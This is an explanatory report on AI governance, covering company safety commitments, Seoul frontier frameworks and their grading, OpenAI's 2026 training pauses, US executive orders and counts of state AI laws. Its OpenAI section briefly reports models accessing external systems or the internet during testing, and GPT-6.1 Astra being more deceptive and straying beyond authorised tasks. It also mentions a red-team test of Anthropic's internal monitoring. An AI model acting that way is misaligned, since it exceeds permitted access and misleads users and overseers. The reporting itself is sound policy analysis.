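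The White House promises did not require companies to disclose their training data, computing power or energy use, so most of this decline does not breach them. A company's two scores can therefore differ widely. OpenAI came first in the White House study with 83% but scored 35 in the 2025 index, while IBM came first in the index and scored 53% in the White House study. Meta's missing technical report is more relevant, because Meta had promised to report publicly on new models. But a shorter document could satisfy that promise, and most of the evidence for Meta's reporting score came from the model card for Llama 3.3, a brief summary published with the model.

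### What happened to the promises after Biden left office?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but the companies had made their promises separately, and Wang and colleagues note that these "were not undone". However, the administration that had promised to remind companies of their responsibilities had left office, and each company could decide for itself how seriously to take its promises.

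In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its site, a change noticed by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honour them. The removal made the promises harder to find, but it is not evidence that Anthropic stopped red-teaming its models or protecting their weights. In July 2026, Anthropic still had a page on how it was meeting its voluntary commitments, organised by subject and covering several frameworks together.

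It is also unclear when the promises end, since they were to last only until regulations covered the same issues. California's SB 53 already covers some of those issues for large developers, so a company could argue that part of its promise has expired, and nobody has the job of deciding whether it is right.

Every company that signed the September 2026 accord with the Trump administration, except SpaceX, had also made the 2023 promises. The signatories have agreed to hire external auditors who, if given enough access, could check how well each company protects its model weights without publishing details that would help a thief.

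## Did the Seoul commitments change how developers manage severe risks?

The White House promises covered testing models but did not specify what companies should do if a test found something dangerous. Companies that signed the later Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, agreed to set in advance a level of risk they would not accept, and to stop if they could not bring a model's risk below it.

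AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight parts. In short, the companies promised to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards
- explain how they would keep risks within those thresholds
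- describe what they would do if a model crossed one, including, in the extreme, neither developing nor deploying it
- keep improving their ability to do all this
- assign roles and resources inside the company
- tell the public how they were carrying out the promises, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details
- explain what part outsiders play in checking them

Each company also had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The companies could change their approach later, provided they gave their reasons publicly.

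Sixteen companies signed the commitments at first, and the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), listed 20 by 7 February 2025. A company can publish a vague framework or break a strict one, so publication, quality and adherence need separate tests.

### Which companies published a framework?

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023.

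| Signatories | Published a framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Four that joined later | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also finds that eight signatories broke the promise, including all three Chinese ones. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in mid-2026.

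Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul commitments, so the commitments did not prompt all 12. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of UK policy, notes that the commitments drew on these earlier frameworks. The commitments probably mattered more to companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which published their first frameworks in February 2025, close to the deadline.

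Some of those documents were incomplete. The Midas Project (2025) reported on 19 February that ten of the original 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had left at least one component of the promise unfulfilled. It gave six companies an F and no company a grade above B-.

### What is in the frameworks?

Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and the "Critical" level if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a "Critical" model also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

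METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements appear in the 12 documents.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

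The Seoul commitments centred on thresholds and a willingness to stop, but Cohere, Naver and Nvidia published frameworks without capability thresholds. Only six of the 20 signatories (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had thresholds together with conditions for halting both development and deployment.

METR's count sets a low bar, since an element only has to be present. METR credits xAI with thresholds, for example, but a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, considered them "effectively non-binding" because xAI's framework names nobody with the authority to act on them.

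### How good are the frameworks?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the index averages their grades.

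| Company | Signed at Seoul | Safety framework | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F | 0.33 |

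OpenAI's score is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, though one passage of the index lists its grade as a C+. Signing the Seoul commitments made little visible difference at the bottom of the table. Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, got the same grade, and neither published a framework.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, examines only the documents, but in much more detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% on a SaferAI criterion means the framework does not mention it and 100% means exemplary practice. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

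One of the weakest areas was risk tolerance, where every company scored below 25%. A risk tolerance is the most harm a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. For example, a company could set a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" instead, so it is hard for outsiders to tell when a company has exceeded its limit.

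Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, such as audits and a named risk officer, where the best practices add up to 75% and the median is 20%. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. But the field's youth is a poor excuse for low governance scores, because companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer.

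Graders agree that Anthropic is first but disagree about who comes next. The Future of Life Institute puts OpenAI above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17% in July 2025. The year between the two assessments may be part of the reason. Another reason is that they count different things. About 2.7 points of Google DeepMind's lead come from a category for boosting safety research, which is unrelated to the text of a framework.

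The agreement about Anthropic is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the graders are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess frameworks, and it uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. Like the White House study, all the graders depend heavily on what companies disclose.

Some of the Institute's indicators reflect its own idea of progress. For example, a company gets credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Someone who cares most about innovation could reasonably count that endorsement against the company. The framework grades are less open to this objection, since even someone who wants no new laws may want a company's safety policy to be clear.

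### Did companies tighten or loosen their frameworks?

Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and models used inside the company. Meta described its threats in more detail. Anthropic added outside reviews of its risk reports, and METR reviewed two of the reports in 2026. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. This test is some of the best available evidence on whether developers follow their frameworks, because an outsider tested a system rather than reviewing a document.

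By contrast, developers weakened their pledges to stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards, Google DeepMind in effect dropped its earlier pause commitments, and Meta weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

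A serious argument for these changes is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But every developer can make the same argument about the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry without any company feeling responsible.

The Seoul text allows revisions, so a company can loosen its framework without necessarily breaking its commitments. But companies also committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds, with no exception for what rivals do. As I read the text, a company that adds such an exception is promising less than it did in Seoul.

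### What did OpenAI do in 2026?

The index's evidence ends in June 2026, before the most informative episodes. OpenAI had loosened its written pledge, but over the next few months it twice stopped some of its most important work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some frontier training |
| By 11 September | OpenAI has launched GPT-6 Astra, and its chief executive has discussed a joint pause with rivals |
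| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | News outlets report that OpenAI has shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 9 October | OpenAI announces that it has dismissed three safety researchers |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's caution in August to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and began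 to rewrite its safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI moved resources towards safety.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later. The release is compatible with the Preparedness Framework if OpenAI had found the safeguards sufficient, but the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI, whose leaders can override the internal safety advisory group.

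The September pause was broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are changes in conduct, though the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

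During that pause, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. This comes close to what the Seoul text asked for, since OpenAI tested the model before deployment and held it back because of the results.

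The dismissals are harder to interpret. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken its policies on sensitive information, called this a "breach of trust", and denied that the decision was related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Korbak as saying that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. The three also fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement.

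Public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information even from a trusted evaluator, and it can also use confidentiality rules to punish critics. The answer matters for judging adherence because much of what outsiders know about a framework comes from the staff who apply it.

### Promises, laws, business or incidents?

Incidents best explain the timing of the two pauses, since each came after a model reached something it should not have. The Preparedness Framework seems to have mattered too, because it gave OpenAI a threshold to compare Astra with and requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level. But OpenAI adopted the framework before the Seoul summit, so the summit explains little of what the company did.

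Laws explain developers' safety documents better than the Seoul commitments do. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. It kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Governments can also intervene more directly. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive in June 2026 to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release, and later applied similar restrictions to an OpenAI model. Such orders give developers another reason to be careful.

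Commercial interest could have pushed OpenAI toward a pause or away from one. The company says its pause puts it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But it was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and that the company faced resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Pausing training may be less of a sacrifice in those conditions, although there is no direct evidence that they motivated the pause. Commercial interest may also have influenced OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra, since a model that deceives its users is a bad product as well as a dangerous one.

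OpenAI could help outsiders separate these causes by publishing who made each decision and which threshold or test result they relied on. It has moved some way in this direction. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. For now, the company describes full safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) as an aspiration.

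### What have governments agreed?

The company promises came out of a series of summits at which governments made promises of their own.

| Summit | Main result for governments | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on the risks of frontier AI | None among the leading AI powers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A leaders' declaration and a ministerial statement on severe risks | China |
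| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A broad declaration on the benefits and security of AI | None among the leading AI powers |

Ten countries and the EU supported the leaders' declaration in Seoul, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministerial statement was more specific. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI before the Paris summit. Such thresholds would have made companies' frameworks much easier to compare, but the Paris statement contained none.

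Signing a commitment is also a poor predictor of what a developer will do later. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's testing institute pre-release access.

The summits have no permanent body to check whether companies keep their commitments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that each host government provides its own secretariat, and suggests a permanent one that could do this. In practice, non-profits such as METR and the Midas Project have done the checking.

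The lack of an international mechanism matters more now that companies have made their pledges conditional. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all supported the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under terms that others could verify. Governments would probably have to arrange such a joint stop, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two most important governments, those of the United States and China, are growing further apart.

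### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In a more modest effort, the G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The OECD later built a reporting framework in which organisations answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code. This makes their answers easier to compare than the Seoul frameworks, which each company structures as it likes.

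The main product so far is a set of public reports and a September 2025 OECD analysis of them by Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito. The Future of Life Institute calls it one of the first comparative views of how companies manage risk, and gives developers credit in its own index for taking part. However, the reports are outputs, which don't by themselves show that risk management has changed. Companies write their own answers, and a developer with something to hide can decline to submit a report.

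## What did the US executive orders on AI achieve?

Executive orders are easier to check than company promises because they usually require named agencies to complete specific tasks by set dates. An observer can count how many tasks the agencies completed, how many they completed on time, and how many of the results remained in place after a new president took office. These counts measure only implementation, since an agency can publish a required report on time and then ignore it.

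### The orders of 2019 and 2020

President Trump signed two orders on AI in his first term. Executive Order 13859, from February 2019, directed agencies to support AI research, share data and computing power with researchers, and reduce barriers to the use of AI. Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, set nine principles for the government's own use of AI and required most agencies to publish an annual inventory of their uses.

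In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked whether agencies had done what these two orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020 required. They divided the three texts into 45 requirements, such as an instruction that an agency "shall publish" something, and searched public sources in October and November 2022 for evidence that each had been met. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

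Their headline finding is that they could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements, and in their detailed results the share is about 27%. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they give for each text.

| Text | Requirements | Implemented | Not implemented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| 2020 order | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
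| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

The paper's summary table swaps the headings "implemented" and "not implemented". The paper also gives the number of implemented requirements as 11, although its percentages work out to 12.

The study lists the status of 26 requirements as "unknown". If agencies had met all of them, the true completion rate would be 84%. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders could not follow the work than that agencies did little of it.

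The evidence on timing is clearer. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was about 16 months late in issuing a memo on how agencies should regulate AI, and a report on cloud computing for researchers was about as late. Agencies missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act, so a statute does not guarantee better implementation than an order.

Lawrence and colleagues also looked at two requirements that applied to many agencies, one of which was to publish a plan setting out the agency's powers to regulate AI. Of the 41 agencies that probably had to do this, five had published a plan by November 2022, 18 months after the deadline. The plans counted as completed include both the Department of Energy's, which had "None" in every section, and the Department of Health and Human Services', which listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions.

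The other requirement was to publish an inventory of AI uses. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 168 had not published one, though some of them may not have used AI. Among 49 that an earlier study had found using AI, 23 (47%) had not published an inventory. Published inventories also had gaps. For example, Customs and Border Protection left out a facial recognition system that it described on its public website.

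Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of expertise and leadership, along with vague instructions. The 2020 order did not make clear which bodies counted as agencies, and agencies had to work out for themselves which software counted as AI. Officials may also have put less effort into that order because Trump signed it after losing the election and they did not expect it to last.

Public attention may have helped. After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation. Some might have done so anyway, but by then they were about nine months late.

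### How much of Biden's order did agencies complete?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was much larger. Researchers from three Stanford groups identified 150 requirements in it and tracked each one, as Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* explains. They used the same approach as the earlier Stanford study.

After 90 days the White House reported 29 completed actions, covering 21 of the requirements that were due by then. Stanford HAI verified 11 of those 21 as fully implemented (52%). Public evidence suggested that eight others were still in progress, although the White House had counted them as complete. After 180 days, Stanford HAI confirmed 49 of the 69 due requirements that the White House had reported complete (71%).

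Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) reports that agencies said they had met every deadline up to 26 July 2024. In October, the White House announced that agencies had completed more than a hundred actions, all on schedule, according to Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024). Stanford HAI last updated the implementation status in its tracker on 18 June 2024, so the tracker does not verify these later claims.

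The two studies' completion rates, 27% and 71%, do not show that completion rose, because they cover different sets of requirements. The 27% is a share of all the requirements in three texts, including those with no deadline. The 71% is a share of the requirements that had fallen due and that the White House had already said were complete. A fairer comparison would use only requirements with deadlines in both cases.

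Still, the improvement was probably real. Agencies completed at least 49 tasks under the new order within six months, whereas important work under the 2019 order was more than a year late. Stanford HAI credits the new order's clearer tasks, deadlines and reporting requirements, and suggests that the administration had learned from the earlier failures. The researchers have some stake in that explanation because they had recommended clearer instructions, but it fits the evidence.

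Agencies also had to appoint chief AI officers and publish plans for complying with the budget office's rules on their use of AI. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found significant progress on both, but also a need for more consistent compliance across agencies. The report came out in January 2025, the month Trump revoked the order.

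### What survived the revocation?

Biden's order lasted 448 days. Revoking it did not automatically undo everything agencies had produced under it, as five of its best-known elements show.

| Element | What happened to it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty for large training runs | The Commerce Department had proposed a rule but not finalised it | Ended |
| AI Safety Institute | It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 | Renamed |
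| Budget office's rules for agencies | The office issued new rules in April 2025 | Replaced |
| Inventories of government AI use | Agencies still publish them | Kept |
| NIST guidance | NIST still maintains its main framework | Kept |

The reporting duty was the order's most direct demand on developers. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, above which a company would have to report on a model's training, the security of its weights and its red-teaming results. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* describes Biden's order as imposing testing and reporting requirements on developers, but this is an overstatement because the proposed reporting rule never took effect.

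The word "safety" was removed from the AI Safety Institute's name, but the institute continued to test models. Longterm Wiki links to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement announcing the change, and Prabhakar and colleagues cite the renamed centre's 2026 work on how far Chinese models are behind American ones. However, the centre's role in overseeing new frontier models may have shrunk. According to the Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the government's early-access framework covers. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, is only one of several bodies the lead agencies must consult.

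The Federation of American Scientists notes that both administrations issued major guidance on how agencies should use AI. The new rules fell between a modest revision and a complete reversal of the old ones, since they kept appeals but dropped express notice.

The inventories are the clearest success, and they began with Trump's 2020 order. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* describes how the Biden administration continued the first Trump administration's work on government use of AI. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into the defence authorization law for 2023, so a president can no longer end it just by revoking an order. According to Digital Government Hub's (2026) summary of the Brookings study, reported uses grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to more than 3,600 at 41 agencies. That growth partly reflects wider use of AI and probably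 also better reporting.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also predates Biden's order, which added guidance on generative AI. The framework remains in place, but the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) tells NIST to remove its references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change.

Both elements that survived under their own names therefore predated Biden's order. The duty most affected by revocation was new, burdened companies and divided the parties. Software Improvement Group, a software company, reports that Trump also acted on two other Biden orders, amending Executive Order 14144 in June 2025 and revoking Executive Order 14141 the following month.

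### Trump's 2025 orders and the AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179, issued in January 2025, required a review of the work done under Biden's order. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, it also required presidential advisers to write an action plan within 180 days. The budget office had 60 days to revise its rules for agencies.

The budget office was at least a week late, and the White House released the plan on 23 July 2025, a day after the 180 days ran out. Both delays were trivial compared with those of 2019. The review is harder to assess because the order did not require anyone to publish the findings.

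The AI Action Plan is a list of recommended policies for federal agencies, so it has less legal force than an order. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the plan's main items are proposals, though on the day of its release Trump also signed three orders that put some of them into effect. The orders dealt with data centre permits, AI exports and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy.

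Sources differ on how many actions the AI Action Plan contains. The usual figure is more than 90, but the law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) counts over 100 directives, and the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* counts 103 recommendations. The total used affects the completion rate. For example, 60 completed actions would be 67% of 90 but 58% of 103.

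The Wilson Center found that there had been progress on a majority of the plan's 103 items after a year, but that work was still under way on infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports. Akin reports that White House officials had expected to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, so the administration missed its own target for at least part of it. "Progress" is a much weaker standard than the full implementation that Stanford's researchers looked for, so the two results should not be compared.

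Some of the plan's results are more substantial than others. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* reports that several recommendations have become working programmes that agencies use to modernise their technology and train staff. By contrast, AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* lists the signing of the December 2025 order on state AI laws among the actions implemented or initiated. Signing an order only produces another policy document, which must then be implemented.

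The plan may also be less durable than its completion record suggests, even under the president who commissioned it. Whitford and Dress (2026) argue in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's response to security problems has departed from the plan and created market uncertainty. The Commerce Department's intervention against Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, is hard to reconcile with a plan to remove regulatory barriers.

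The December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

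These steps show that agencies acted on the order, but not that it achieved its aim, because an order cannot undo a state law. A court, Congress or the state itself has to do that, and Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that states were continuing to legislate. Someone who thinks the state laws are harmful should therefore regard the order as unfinished, even if officials have completed every task in it.

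### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Trump postponed Executive Order 14409 before signing it on 2 June 2026. Earlier drafts had asked developers to give the government 90 days of access to frontier models before release, but the final version asked for up to 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The order has eight tasks with deadlines of 30 or 60 days. Some are easy to check, such as setting up the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Two others require officials to "prioritize" the cyber defence of certain systems through appropriate action, and almost any activity would meet that requirement.

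The most important task was to design the voluntary framework for early access. On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. But the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials reviewed the framework with technology companies. Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) describes the version they reviewed as the current draft, which raises some doubt about how complete it was.

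Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the framework covers only closed models and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that bring a model within its scope. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reports that it has no process for companies to publicly report incidents in which models cause harm before release. Officials did not let companies photograph the final version, so some companies were relying on memory.

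There are good reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret. The order classifies the test for dangerous cyber capabilities, and publishing that test could help an adversary or let a developer train a model to pass it. Companies also need to protect trade secrets. But these reasons do not apply to basic facts such as which types of model the framework covers, and the order does not classify the framework itself.

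Officially, the White House completed this task on time, but an independent tracker would have to mark it "unknown", like more than half of the requirements in the study by Lawrence and colleagues. The White House decided in 2026 not to publish, whereas agencies in 2022 often failed to publish what they should have.

Completion rates also give every action the same weight, whatever its importance. Trump's September 2026 order on the term "Super Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes, would score well on the first two measures because agencies can change a term quickly and anyone can check it. A simple count would treat the order as equal to a national clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

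### Did speed justify the use of orders?

The best argument for executive orders is that the realistic alternative was often inaction. Axios observed in July 2024 that the executive branch, rather than Congress, was leading federal AI policy. Agencies produced guidance and appointed officials within months. If that work was useful, people benefited even though the order lasted only 15 months. The government can also revise an order quickly when the technology changes, while an outdated statute may stay in force for years.

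A counterargument is that everyone knew a new president could revoke the order in a day. In October 2024, Axios was already reporting Republican threats to do so. Supporters hoped completed work would protect it. That July, Axios had suggested that the order would be much harder for a Trump administration to repeal if agencies had finished most of the tasks. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Obama administration official, said it would make no sense for the next president to throw away the agencies' work and start again.

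Carson was partly right, since much of the technical and administrative work continued in some form. But finishing most of the tasks did not prevent the revocation. A new government keeps completed work that it also finds useful, but a president will not keep a duty he considers harmful just because many reports have been finished.

Executive orders sometimes remain in effect after the other party takes power. Trump's 2019 and 2020 orders were still in force almost two years into Biden's presidency, when Lawrence and colleagues studied them, and the White House still lists them in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. Both parties wanted agencies to use AI and keep track of it, but they disagreed about whether the government should place duties on developers.

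The Biden administration was right to act quickly, but it seems to have put too little effort into protecting the reporting rule, the part of its order most at risk. It reported more than a hundred completed actions but left that rule unfinished. If the Commerce Department had issued a final rule in early 2024, the next administration would probably have needed a new rulemaking to remove it, which would have given companies and researchers time to object. The protection would still have been limited, because the new administration could have declined to enforce the rule in the meantime.

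Trump's recent orders have the same weakness. The next president could revoke Executive Order 14409 in January 2029. The early-access framework would be less likely to survive than NIST's guidance or the inventories, because no statute supports it and it has no published text that companies could continue to follow.

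## How many US AI bills become law, and what do the counts show?

People often measure progress in American AI governance by counting laws, because statutes are harder to undo than executive orders. By the best-known count, US states enacted one AI law in 2016, 49 in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

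### How trackers count AI laws

The state figures come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. For Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), researchers searched the websites of all 50 state legislatures for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and counted laws whose final text contained it. They also added laws from a list kept by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, even if the phrase was missing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the source of the 2025 figure, mentions only the keyword search, so the method may have changed slightly.

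A keyword search is consistent and repeatable, but it counts every law equally. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which placed duties on companies across the economy, counts the same as a Massachusetts act from that year that provides $1.26 billion for government technology, including $25 million for AI.

The count also combines laws that regulate AI with laws that limit regulation. In 2025 Montana passed a Right to Compute Act, which limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computing resources, including AI tools. It counts the same as California's safety law for frontier developers.

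Other trackers give different totals for 2025. The table compares the AI Index with MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), and figures from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which its director reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

| Tracker | State AI laws in 2025 | What it counts |
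|---|---|---|
| Brennen | 159 | AI laws, with 37 laws on data centres counted separately |
| Stanford HAI | 150 | Laws whose final text contains "artificial intelligence" |
| MultiState | 145 | A broad group that includes study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 20 | Bills likely to affect private developers and users of AI directly, including some still awaiting a governor's signature |

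*More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports roughly 100 laws in 38 states, while Brennen found new AI laws in 46. The three largest totals are close, but this is weak evidence that they are right because the trackers use different definitions and may be counting different laws.

National totals are even more sensitive to method. The 2025 edition of the AI Index listed 27 national AI laws for the United States from 2016 to 2024. The 2026 edition covers one more year but lists only 25. Russia's total fell from 20 to 5. The totals fell mainly because Stanford HAI changed its method and now uses data from Digital Policy Alert, a separate tracker. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) describes the new method as a mix of automated searches, AI analysis of legal texts and manual checks.

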